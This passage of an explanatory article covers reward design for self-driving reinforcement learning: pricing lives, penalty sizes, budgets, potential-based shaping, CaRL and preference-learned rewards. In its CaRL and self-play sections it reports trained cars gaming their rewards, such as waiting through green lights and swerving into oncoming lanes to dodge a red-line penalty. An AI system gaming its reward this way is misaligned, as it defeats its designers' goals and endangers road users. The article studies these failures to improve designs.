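Other penalties are harder to set. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, time in court or prison, and also imposes costs on the police and courts. A car that brakes later than passengers expect can frighten them, even if it was always going to stop in time. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers to rate each trip, but suggest that whether passengers use the service again may be better evidence.

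Many people object to putting any price on life. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped giving dollar values for the health benefits of limiting air pollution. The agency said such figures suggested more certainty than was warranted, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the dollar value of human life* quotes critics who said the agency now valued a life at zero, and a spokesperson who replied that leaving out a dollar figure didn't mean ignoring the harm.

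A regulator can at least give that reply, because officials can weigh an unpriced harm by judgement before they decide. A reward function has no such stage, so a harm without a number counts as zero. A designer who refuses to use money still implicitly puts a price on a life. The penalties for a death and for a minute's delay together imply how many minutes of delay are as bad as one death, and anyone who knows what a minute is worth can convert that to dollars.

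The EPA's point about certainty is a better objection, but it applies to every way of choosing weights. A designer can test how much it matters by training with half the figure and then with twice the figure. Either one changes the break-even risk by a factor of two, which is small compared with the errors Knox and colleagues found.

People also disagree about whether every life should have the same value. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance from 2024 that, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026), valued people under 18 at twice the adult figure. The commission cited weak evidence, the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits. A car that used the doubled figure would move towards an adult to avoid a child whenever this added less than twice as much risk to the adult as it removed from the child. It would also have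 to estimate people's ages from camera images.

The value of a statistical life is estimated from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, but beside the crowded pavement, the passengers get the smoother ride and the pedestrians bear the risk. A designer can use a price to check whether the total gain exceeds the total harm, but not whether the pedestrians are treated fairly. The figure is also least reliable when the risk is large, since few people would accept $14.2 million for certain death. Monetary values are therefore more useful for setting the trade-offs of everyday driving than for deciding whom to hit in an unavoidable crash.

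### How large a penalty is large enough?

A designer who wants a system to avoid an event, whatever reward the event would bring, can calculate a penalty large enough to guarantee this. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) do so in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* for systems in which each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. The engineer lists the unsafe states, such as touching a pedestrian. Some other states are not yet unsafe but inevitably lead to an unsafe one, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. Thomas and colleagues assume that the unsafe state then follows within H steps. For a car, the stopping time sets an upper limit on H.

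After a violation, the system receives −C at every step for ever. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and γ is the discount per step, as before. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps before the penalties start, while a safe action leads to at least r_min at every step. The safe action always scores higher if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Thomas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and H = 10 in their experiments. If rewards run from 0 to 1, C has to exceed 0.106 per step. Applied at every step forever, this is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6. A penalty of 10.57 that arrives after ten steps is worth 9.56 points today, which equals the most the system can earn in those ten steps after discounting.

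A longer horizon requires a larger penalty, because the system can earn more before the violation and the discount shrinks the penalty further.

| Steps before the violation (H) | Time at ten steps a second | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 10.6 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 173 |
| 500 | 50 seconds | about 15,100 |

These penalties are small because the violation is certain. If driving on had only a 1% chance of ending in a violation, a penalty of 10.6 would lower the reward by about 0.1 points on average, and a small gain in progress would outweigh it. Thomas and colleagues also describe a method for systems that can't predict exactly what their actions will do, which is to plan for the worst outcome the system predicts is possible. In practice they averaged over several predictions instead, because planning for the worst made the system too cautious to explore. In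 simulated tasks where robots learned to run without falling over, their algorithm had far fewer violations than several alternatives and earned similar rewards. This is good evidence that the approach works when falls are predictable a short time ahead, but much weaker evidence that it works in traffic, where other people's actions are uncertain.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. They consider tasks that finish in either a safe or an unsafe end, and define a reward for unsafe ends called the Minmax penalty:

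R̄ = min{r_min, (r_min − r_max) · D/K}

The diameter, D, is the longest average time to finish from any starting point, across all policies that are sure to finish eventually. The controllability, K, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe end. For each pair of policies, the designer finds the largest difference in that chance at any starting point. K is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. It is 1 if outcomes are certain and falls towards 0 as they become more random. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that if unsafe ends score below R̄, the best policy has the lowest possible chance of an unsafe end.

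The paper's simplest example has a start, a midpoint and two ends. The goal is two steps from the start, through the midpoint, and the unsafe end is one step away. Each step loses 1 point. If every move succeeds, D = 2 and K = 1, so the Minmax penalty is −2. This makes sense because the safe route loses 2 points, and a milder penalty would let the agent lose fewer points by finishing at the unsafe end.

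Now suppose that 40% of moves fail. A failed move from the start leads the wrong way, and one at the midpoint leaves the system where it is. Heading for the goal then ends safely 60% of the time, and heading for the unsafe end does so 40% of the time. K falls to 0.2, and the Minmax penalty grows to −2/0.2 = −10. Comparing the two returns shows that any penalty below about −2.7 would have been enough. The Minmax penalty is therefore better understood as a size that is certain to be sufficient than as the smallest that works, which is how Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe it. In their own tests with many failed moves, a smaller penalty that ignored the diameter also produced safe policies.

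D and K are impractical to calculate for a real task, so the algorithm instead tracks the highest and lowest returns the system has predicted so far and uses the gap between them as the penalty. When the system reaches an unsafe end, its predictions fall and the penalty grows. In a simulated navigation task where touching a hazard ended the run, this penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, but the robot earned less reward because it took longer routes around the hazards.

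For a car, that caution could become extreme. Like strict priority, the Minmax penalty minimises the chance of an unsafe end regardless of other goals, so the car would take a route three hours longer for the slightest reduction in risk. When policies differ so little in safety, K is tiny and the penalty is very large. With K = 0.000001, a diameter of 1,000 steps and rewards from 0 to 1, the penalty is a billion.

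The Minmax penalty also treats all unsafe outcomes alike, as a binary label does. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby, and suggest multiplying the penalty by a weight for each kind of harm. The designer would then again have to decide how much each harm counts relative to the others. Their method also covers only harms that end the run, so it couldn't set a penalty for hard braking.

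### Limiting harm to a budget

Designers often find it easier to say how many collisions are tolerable than how many points each should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning, also called safe reinforcement learning, lets them do so. The designer defines a cost separately from the reward and sets a budget B for its expected total. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return J(π) among those that keep within the budget:

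maximise J(π), subject to cost(π) ≤ B

A common method, which Li and Okhrin use, introduces a number λ called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise

J(π) − λ · (cost(π) − B)

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the policy exceeds the budget, λ rises. If the policy is under budget, λ falls, though never below zero. While λ is fixed, the term λB is the same for every policy, so the policy is simply maximising J(π) − λ · cost(π). That is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The multiplier is therefore a price, and training finds it instead of the designer.

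Imagine that a car could learn only three styles of driving:

| Style | Points per million km | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Steady | 980,000 | 2 |
| Slow | 900,000 | 1 |

Changing from brisk to steady gives up 20,000 points to prevent 8 collisions, or 2,500 points each. Changing from steady to slow gives up 80,000 points to prevent one. With a budget of two collisions, λ starts at zero and rises until it passes 2,500, when steady becomes the best style. With a budget of one, it has to pass 80,000. Reducing the budget by one collision therefore makes the required penalty per collision 32 times as large. A designer who looks only at the budget may not notice this, so it helps to check after training whether λ is reasonable.

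A practical advantage of a budget over a fixed penalty is that the penalty weight λ adjusts when other rewards change. If the designer doubles the reward for progress, λ rises to compensate, whereas a fixed collision penalty becomes half as large relative to that reward.

But a budget gives the car no reason to do better than the limit. If the brisk style had caused only 1.9 collisions per million kilometres, λ would have stayed at zero, and the car wouldn't have given up any points to prevent them. Keeping a modest collision penalty in the reward solves this. A budget on the total also doesn't control who bears the risk, so most of the allowed collisions could happen outside one school.

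Li and Okhrin compared several ways of handling their cost on 75 recorded traffic scenes not used in training. The table gives average risk, as measured by their formula.

| Treatment of the cost | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limited to 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Limited to 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Limited to 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

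Risk to others fell as the limit became stricter, and all three limits did better than subtracting a penalty with a fixed weight from the reward. This doesn't show that limits are better than penalties in general, because a higher weight might have matched their results. Risk also varied a great deal within each group, with standard deviations of 0.07 or more for risk to others. The comparison does suggest that adjusting the weight during training can keep the designer from setting it too low.

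Setting a budget also doesn't guarantee that a system will stay within it. When Li and Okhrin trained with a limit of 1.0, their full system settled within it, but the versions that lacked either a memory of recent events or extra practice on rare, risky moments did not. In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' navigation task, two standard constrained methods with a budget of zero still failed relatively often. The researchers add that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward.

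Li and Okhrin use one budget for all levels of harm, so hard brakes can again be traded against collisions at a fixed rate. Suppose a hard brake counts as 1, a collision counts as 100 and the budget is 200 per thousand kilometres. The budget then allows 200 hard brakes and no collisions, or two collisions and no hard brakes, and training will favour whichever earns more reward. To prevent this, the designer has to give each level of severity its own budget, such as one for hard brakes, one for minor collisions and one for serious collisions. Training then finds a separate penalty size for each.

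Separate budgets for minor and serious collisions can still put the penalties in the wrong order. If minor collisions are hard to avoid, their penalty might rise to 500, while the penalty for serious collisions is zero because the car is already within that budget. The car would then gain 500 points by turning a minor collision into a serious one. The designer can prevent this by setting one budget for all collisions and a stricter one for serious collisions. A serious collision then counts against both budgets, so its penalty is the sum of the two multipliers and can never be lower than the penalty for a minor collision.

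The limit on the worst harms is the hardest to enforce, because training has to estimate how often they happen. If the limit is one death per 100 million kilometres, a simulation of 10 million kilometres will probably contain no deaths even if the car is at twice the limit. Li and Okhrin avoid waiting for collisions by scoring predicted risk at every step. Their limits of 0.6 to 1.0 apply to the total of those scores, so a designer would have to work out how many deaths per kilometre each limit allows before comparing it with the record of human drivers.

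## Combining penalties into a reward that can be learned

The way a designer combines penalties into one number per step can change how the trained car drives, even if the penalties and their sizes stay the same. The designer can subtract penalties from the reward for progress, multiply that reward by a factor below 1, or end the run when something bad happens.

### Adding, multiplying and ending the run

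Suppose a car earns 100 points for completing a route, spread evenly along the way. One designer subtracts 1 point for each hard brake and 50 for each collision. Another multiplies the trip's total by 0.99 for each hard brake and by 0.5 for each collision. Under both designs, the car continues after a collision and finishes the route. A third designer ends the run at a collision, lets the car keep the points it has earned, and doesn't penalize hard braking.

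| Trip | Adding | Multiplying | Ending the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth arrival | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Arrival with one hard brake | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| One collision, halfway | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One collision, after 90% of the route | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Three collisions, the first halfway | −50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three designs score the first three trips almost the same but differ on the later ones. When penalties are summed, each collision subtracts 50 points, so a car with many collisions scores lower than a parked one. A car early in training can therefore learn not to move.

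Multiplying the penalties avoids that problem because the total never falls below zero. For the same reason, however, a trip with a crash still scores higher than staying parked. Each further collision also deducts fewer points than the one before (50, then 25, then 12.5), so the score does little to discourage a car that has already crashed twice from crashing again.

When a collision ends the run, the car loses the points it could still have earned, which is 50 halfway through and 10 near the end. The designer doesn't have to set a penalty size, but can't match the penalty to the severity of the event. If a hard brake also ended the run, the car would lose as many points as it would for a crash at the same spot, so milder events need one of the other two methods.

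A designer can also apply a factor only to the progress a car makes during the penalized behavior. This works well for speeding but badly for hard braking, because a car coming to a stop makes little progress. For hard braking, the factor has to stay in force for some time afterwards to have much effect.

### How benchmarks score a hard brake and a collision

Driving benchmarks also combine penalties, and many designers try to match their reward to the score they hope to improve. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used scores. One is the leaderboard score for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction and does not measure comfort. *CaRL* takes 0.65 as the median factor, so one infraction with that factor lowers a perfect score of 100 to 65.

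The other score comes from nuPlan, which builds 15-second scenes from recorded traffic. The score has two parts. The first multiplies scores for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making progress, and a zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. The second averages route completion, time to collision (TTC), speed-limit compliance and comfort, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2.

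*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses a similar structure for its benchmark. A car scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise its score is a weighted sum of alignment with the lane (0.5), keeping to the centre (0.3) and comfort (0.2). Comfort depends on how many time steps the car spends above limits such as 3 m/s² of acceleration or braking.

The full stop beside the crowded pavement, braking from 15 m/s at 4.5 m/s², shows how much these scores differ. The deceleration exceeds nuPlan's limit of 4.05 m/s². The table assumes that the stop loses all of nuPlan's comfort score and that the car otherwise drives perfectly. For *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the table assumes a ten-second scene and ignores jerk.

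| Score | Trip with the hard brake | Trip with a collision | Collision risk worth taking to avoid the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA leaderboard | 100 | about 65 | None |
| nuPlan | 87.5 | 0 | 12.5% |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* | 97.8 | 0 | 2.2% |

A planner that maximised its expected nuPlan score would accept a one-in-eight chance of a collision to avoid one hard brake, which nobody would want on a road. nuPlan's weights are meant for comparing planners over many scenes, but a developer who copies them into a reward function also copies this risk tolerance. Under CARLA's score, by contrast, a car can brake hard at every junction without losing a point.

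The scores also assign fault differently. CARLA penalises a car for being hit from behind, so stopping hard in front of a lorry can still lower its score. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, whose fault rules follow nuPlan's, a car hit from behind is at fault only if it was changing lanes.

Multiplying penalty factors over a long route can bring almost every score close to zero. Jaeger and colleagues simulated a car that handles 84% of hazards correctly on a route with 90 hazards. Even if the car always finished the route, its driving score would average 0.6 out of 100.

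A car can also score better by driving less. A car that has driven half of a CARLA route without an infraction has 50 points. If it then finished the route but committed two infractions, its score would fall to about 42. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports a similar result. On one set of CARLA routes, the paper's Transformer model completed 80% of the distance, while another model completed 52% and hit other vehicles more often. The Transformer still scored only 17, compared with 27 for the other model, largely because of red-light violations.

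Most of those red-light violations occurred because the training and CARLA defined a violation differently. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's violations across their tests and estimated that the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red in 84% of them. Their training penalised touching a red line, while CARLA also penalises a car that hasn't fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

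### Why rare, large penalties are hard to learn from

A learner has to estimate the average penalty for each way of driving from experience, and rare events make that estimate unreliable. Suppose a car crashes once in 10,000 trips and the penalty for a crash is 10,000 points. The average crash penalty is then 1 point per trip. But a batch of 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no crash, which gives an estimate of zero. A batch with one crash gives an estimate of 10 points per trip. Estimating the average to within about 10% takes roughly a hundred crashes, or a million trips.

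Raising the crash penalty doesn't give the learner more crashes to learn from, and it makes other things harder to learn. Many versions of PPO, including the one Jaeger and colleagues used, rescale the advantage estimates in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If one trip out of 1,000 scores −10,000 and the rest score about 0, the standard deviation is about 316 points. A 1-point penalty for hard braking then shrinks to 0.003 and has little effect on learning.

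Even when a crash occurs, the learner has to work out which earlier action caused it. The mistake may have come several seconds before, when the car failed to slow for a van, and the trip may contain thousands of unrelated actions. Rewards for arriving raise the same difficulty. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered around 100 papers that used CARLA and listed sparse rewards among the field's persistent challenges. More than 80% of the work relied on model-free methods, which learn from experience without building a model of how traffic behaves. These methods often need a great deal of experience.

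Designers usually make a reward easier to learn from by shaping it, which gives the learner useful feedback at every step. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed used reward shaping, and thought two more arguably did. The shaped rewards encouraged cars, for example, to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, or to steer straight at all times.

The car may learn to do what the hint rewards rather than what achieves the goal. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the 13 papers. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward that defined the actual goal, and none discussed any guarantee that the shaping left the best policy unchanged. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, on a racing game, reported that the cars didn't take the best line through the course, partly because their reward encouraged them to keep returning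 to the centre of the track.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Such a guarantee has existed since 1999, when Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. In their method, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Each move from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

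F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's discount per step. The car gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves to a less promising one.

Over a whole run, nearly all of these extra rewards cancel. For the first two moves, from s₁ to s₂ to s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁)

The potential of the middle state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. The same happens at every later step, and a run that ends in state s_T earns a total extra reward of

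γ^(T−1)Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₁)

If the designer sets the potential of every end state to zero, only −Φ(s₁) remains, which depends on where the car started and not on how it drove. Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

A plain penalty for closeness to other cars does not cancel in this way. Suppose a car comes up behind a broken-down van on a narrow street. It can pass safely, but it must drive close to the van for three seconds, or 30 steps. Reaching its destination afterwards earns 20 points. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting.

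| | Pass the van and arrive | Wait behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 20 | 0 |
| With a plain penalty of 1 per close step | 20 − 30 = −10 | 0 |
| With a potential of −5 while close | 20 − 5 + 5 = 20 | 0 |

The plain penalty makes waiting forever better than passing. With the potential, the car loses 5 points when it gets close and gets them back when it moves away, so passing keeps its full value however long it takes. The potential still helps early in training because the car loses points as soon as it gets close, long before it has crashed often enough to learn that being close is risky.

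The reward must also return the points deducted for closeness when a run ends in a crash. A car that hits the van moves from a state with potential −5 to an end state with potential 0, so it gets 5 points back. Withholding them would in effect add 5 points to the collision penalty, but only for crashes that begin from a close position.

If a designer wants fewer close passes because they frighten people, and not only because they risk a collision, the reward still needs a plain penalty, since the effect of a potential cancels out. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, which training may never reach, and a badly chosen potential can slow learning.

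### CaRL: one reward for progress

Jaeger and colleagues instead removed most of the hints from the reward. They started from Roach, a popular method for training cars in CARLA. Roach's reward adds up terms for how well the car matches a desired speed, position and heading. A hand-written set of rules computes these desired values at every moment.

Some cars trained on Roach's reward learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward until the light changes. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. A car that sits through the green loses a little reward, then collects the full reward again during the next red, with no risk of a collision. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this, because a car can't keep collecting shaping reward by staying in the same state.

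Many of the training runs eventually moved past this stage, but the cars still tended to slow down as they approached a green light. In one example, a fully trained car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before the light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed down to reach the light during the next red phase.

Their replacement, CaRL, rewards only progress along the route:

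rₜ = RCₜ · Π pₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during step t. Π multiplies together the soft penalty factors pₜ, each between 0 and 1. T is a small penalty that applies only when a run ends badly. The percentages can't add up to more than 100, so a stationary car can't collect reward endlessly.

All three ways of combining penalties appear in this formula. Soft penalties multiply progress, and cover rules that a car may break to avoid something worse:

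| Soft penalty | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in oncoming lanes | 0 |
| Off the lane's centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 to 0 between 0 and 8 km/h over the limit |
| Collision predicted within one second | 0.5 |
| Breaking k of six comfort limits | 1 − 0.5 · k/6 |

Hard penalties end the run when the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. T subtracts 1 further point for collisions and red lights and nothing for the other infractions. Jaeger and colleagues kept it small so that an untrained policy wouldn't lose points by starting to drive. They also never let the comfort factor reach zero, because an untrained policy can't avoid jerky driving and would otherwise earn nothing.

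The factors for comfort and for predicted collisions last for 500 steps in CARLA, or 50 seconds, so they can still penalise a car that has stopped moving. But the braking limit in CARLA is 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can manage, so even an emergency stop is unlikely to exceed it. Jaeger and colleagues set the comfort limits wide because they had no human reference values for CARLA's vehicles. In their nuPlan version, the limit is 4.05 m/s², so the stop beside the pavement would exceed it and reduce the reward for progress by about 8% for the rest of the scene.

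How much reward a car loses by colliding depends heavily on discounting. Jaeger and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, so progress ten seconds ahead counts for only 37% of its undiscounted value. A rough calculation, which isn't in their paper, uses their 1 km training routes and the trained car's average speed of 16.4 km/h. It gives all future progress a discounted value of about 4.6 points, even when 50 points of the route remain. A collision forfeits that progress and incurs the extra point from T, so it reduces the discounted return by about 5.6 points wherever it happens, except near the end of the route.

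By the same calculation, a near miss loses the car about 2.3 points, because it halves the car's progress reward for 50 seconds. A collision just after a near miss would reduce the car's reward by only about 3.3 points, because the car is already earning progress reward at half the usual rate. The car therefore has less incentive than usual to avoid a crash during those 50 seconds.

### The batch-size experiment

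PPO improves a policy in small adjustments, each based on a mini-batch of simulated steps. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars on both rewards with mini-batches of 256 and 1,024 steps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of driving scores over five training runs, measured on CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km with staged hazards.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
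| Roach (added terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (progress only) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The guidance in Roach's reward helped with small mini-batches, but with large ones its cars stayed still on many routes. This happened because a stationary car already scores well for position and heading under Roach's reward, whereas it earns nothing under CaRL's. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth out the randomness that would otherwise get a policy to stop standing still.

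The cars with Roach's reward may have been learning slowly rather than stuck. Larger mini-batches with the same amount of driving mean fewer adjustments, and these cars had begun to accelerate but not to steer when training ended. With each reward at its better setting, the lead of 38 to 34 is also small given the variation between runs.

Large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million steps to 300 million, with mini-batches of 16,384, on one machine with eight graphics processors for a week. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22, but it had trained on only a thirtieth of the data, so the reward can't account for the whole difference. A rule-based planner scored 73 using information about coming hazards that ordinary perception systems don't provide.

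On nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues had to add a constant bonus for every step that the car survived. Scenes there last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and without the bonus the cars rushed to the end and avoided collisions less carefully. CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when the surrounding traffic replayed recordings and 90.6 when it reacted to the car. In a second version, they replaced the soft factors for time to collision, speed and comfort with terms added to progress. Progress, time to collision, speed and comfort were weighted 5:5:4:2, as in nuPlan's score. They also doubled the training. The scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1, and the comfort score against recorded traffic rose from 89 to 97.

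Adding reward terms together can work well, at least where standing still isn't an easy option. Cars in nuPlan start each scene at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so they have to drive. In early tests in CARLA, the same summed reward made driving worse, because a stationary car gets the maximum score for comfort, speed and time to collision (TTC).

All of these results come from simulation, where the cars received the true position and speed of everything around them. Jaeger and colleagues haven't shown that the policy works on a real car. They trained it on seven types of hazard in CARLA, at speeds up to 80 km/h, and it still often missed motorway exits. They used only PPO, and warn that algorithms that learn from one step at a time may struggle when the reward gives so few hints.

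### Penalty weights as inputs

A designer can also train one policy on many penalty sizes. GigaFlow, a 2025 driving system, did this with self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the cars in a scene. Each car starts a run with its own random penalty weights, which the policy receives as inputs along with the car's view of the road. The policy learns to drive under any weights in the range, so the designer can choose the weights after training. Sisask and colleagues cite a reported figure for GigaFlow of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road.

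Sisask and colleagues tried a similar method on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to deploy the result. A car that hits another vehicle at v metres per second loses C · (1 + 0.1v) points, where C is a random number between 0 and 1. The comfort penalty is at most 0.01 points for each step in which acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². With both weights at their maximum, the car loses about 0.33 points for the stop beside the pavement and 2.5 for a collision at 15 m/s. If C is at least 0.5, a collision also ends the run, so the car loses any points it could have earned afterwards.

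The weights changed how the cars drove. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car had a weight that low in 49% of collisions, although such pairs should make up only about 19% of the total. The other car's weight made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a collision with a careless one.

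Cars left the road more often when the penalty weight for doing so was under 0.25, but above that level they all avoided the road edge equally well. Sisask and colleagues suggest that this is because a car has little to gain from hitting the edge. If they are right, a designer needs to be careful mainly with penalties for behavior that has some benefit, such as braking late to save time.

Randomising the weights doesn't fix a badly defined penalty. A late change of light explained 84% of the red-light violations. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the red line, which covered only the lane entering the intersection. The policy also had no reward for stopping at stop signs, and generally stopped at them only when another vehicle was coming. It scored about 30 on CARLA's older test routes, compared with 93 for GigaFlow. GigaFlow's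 network was about ten times as large and had trained on CARLA's own maps, so the rewards explain only part of that difference.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses random weights to create traffic with different driving styles. Its "aggressive" cars have a collision weight of 0.2 and no comfort penalty, while its "normal" and "cautious" cars have a collision weight of 3.0. The cautious cars also have twice the normal comfort weight and have to approach their goals more slowly. In simulation, the aggressive cars collided most and drove least comfortably. But the cautious cars collided slightly more often than the normal ones, apparently because hesitating in dense traffic creates dangerous situations.

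The designer also has to choose ranges wide enough to include the weights they will eventually want, but wider ranges take more training to cover. GigaFlow trained for ten days, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

### Simple and complex rewards in unfamiliar traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also tests whether extra terms in a reward make a policy more robust. It compares the simple and complex rewards described at the start; only the complex one has terms for comfort and lane keeping. Each policy was trained by self-play for 100 billion steps, counted across all cars. The test measured at-fault collisions in 1,000 difficult scenes, first in traffic that drove like the policy and then in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for keeping a safe distance.

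With the simple reward, the collision rate was close to zero in familiar traffic and about ten times as high in the rule-based traffic. More training didn't steadily reduce the rate. The complex reward led to the same pattern with a wider gap. The two rewards also gave collisions different weights, 0.5 and 3.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comfort and lane terms. It does show that grading more kinds of behaviour doesn't replace training in more kinds of traffic.

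However, leaving out the grades has a clear drawback in comfort. On nuPlan, a policy trained with the simple reward scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, while a rule-based planner scored 95. On a set of harder scenes, the policy scored 11.

The paper's planner uses the simple reward for training and applies the graded penalties when the car chooses what to do. At each step, the rule-based planner proposes 15 trajectories and scores them for rule compliance, progress and comfort. If every proposal scores zero, the planner instead simulates the learned policy's most likely actions for one second each and picks the one with the best graded score.

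This combination scored 92.5 on nuPlan overall, compared with 67.2 for the learned policy alone, and its comfort score was 92. Much of that comfort must come from the rule-based planner, which handles routine driving. In the difficult scenes with rule-based traffic, the combination scored 48.5 out of 100, only slightly above the learned policy's 46.7 and about twice the rule-based planner's 24.0. With this approach, a designer doesn't have to make comfort learnable. However, the car has to predict surrounding traffic well enough to grade its options before it acts, and this planner assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current speed.

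## Learning the grades from human judgements

Designers can also set penalties by asking people to judge recorded or simulated trips and fitting a reward function to the answers. This helps most with judgements that are hard to write as a formula. For example, Tesla's score couldn't recognise most justified stops, but a person watching the recording can usually see why the car braked.

### What to ask

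The table shows three kinds of question about the smooth trip, the trip with one hard brake and the collision, with plausible answers.

| Question | Plausible answers | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Was this trip acceptable? | Yes, yes, no | A label |
| Which of these two trips was better? | Smooth over hard brake, hard brake over collision | An order |
| What score from 0 to 10 does this trip deserve? | 10, 9, 0 | A size |

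Scores carry the most information, and Lee and colleagues' robot experiments suggested that mistakes in scores can do less harm than mistakes in labels. But one rater's 8 may be another's 6. Comparisons avoid that problem because raters needn't agree on what an 8 means, but they take more answers. For 12 trajectories, a rater gives 12 labels or 12 scores, whereas there are 66 pairs to compare, and even an efficient sorting method needs around 30 comparisons.

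### From choices to sizes

Comparisons can also yield sizes, as long as people sometimes disagree. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring trip A to trip B depends only on the gap between the two returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

If the returns are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 raises it to 73%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. If a share p of people prefer A, the gap is therefore

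G(A) − G(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

To train a reward function this way, a developer typically uses a neural network that gives each step a reward. The developer adds up the rewards for each trip and adjusts the network until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

Suppose 90% of people prefer the smooth trip to the hard brake, and 99% prefer the hard brake to the collision. The reward gaps are then ln 9, or about 2.2, and ln 99, or about 4.6. With the smooth trip at 0, the hard brake scores −2.2 and the collision −6.8. The second gap is only about twice the first, so a car that maximised this reward would brake hard only if the chance of a collision otherwise exceeded about 32%.

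The collision penalty is so small because the model estimates a penalty's size from how consistently people choose, and people can be consistent about trivial things. If 99% of people prefer a trip that is a minute shorter and otherwise identical, the extra minute also gets a gap of 4.6. The remaining 1% may have clicked the wrong button, in which case the gap mostly measures how often people misclick.

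Unanimous answers set no upper limit on the gap. If 100 people out of 100 prefer the hard brake to the collision, a larger gap always fits their answers slightly better:

| Gap | Probability of 100 unanimous answers |
|---|---|
| 4.6 | 37% |
| 6.9 | 90% |
| 13.8 | 99.99% |

The answers make a gap of 1 very unlikely but can hardly distinguish 14 from 14,000, so the gap that training produces depends on the developer's settings. Training maximises the logarithm of the answers' probability, and developers often subtract a term such as k/2 times the square of the gap to discourage large rewards. With 100 unanimous answers, the fitted gap is 3.4 if k is 1 and 7.2 if k is 0.01. Asking more people doesn't solve the problem. If a collision should count as much as a million hard brakes, its penalty has to be about 2.2 million, and no survey could measure a gap that large.

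The estimated gap between a hard brake and a fatal crash also depends on which trips are compared. If 99% prefer the hard brake in a direct comparison, the gap is 4.6. Suppose the designer instead adds two outcomes between them, a bump at walking pace and a crash that breaks someone's leg, and asks only about neighbouring pairs. If 99% prefer the milder outcome in each pair, the three gaps add up to 13.8.

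### Gambles, scores and sizes set by hand

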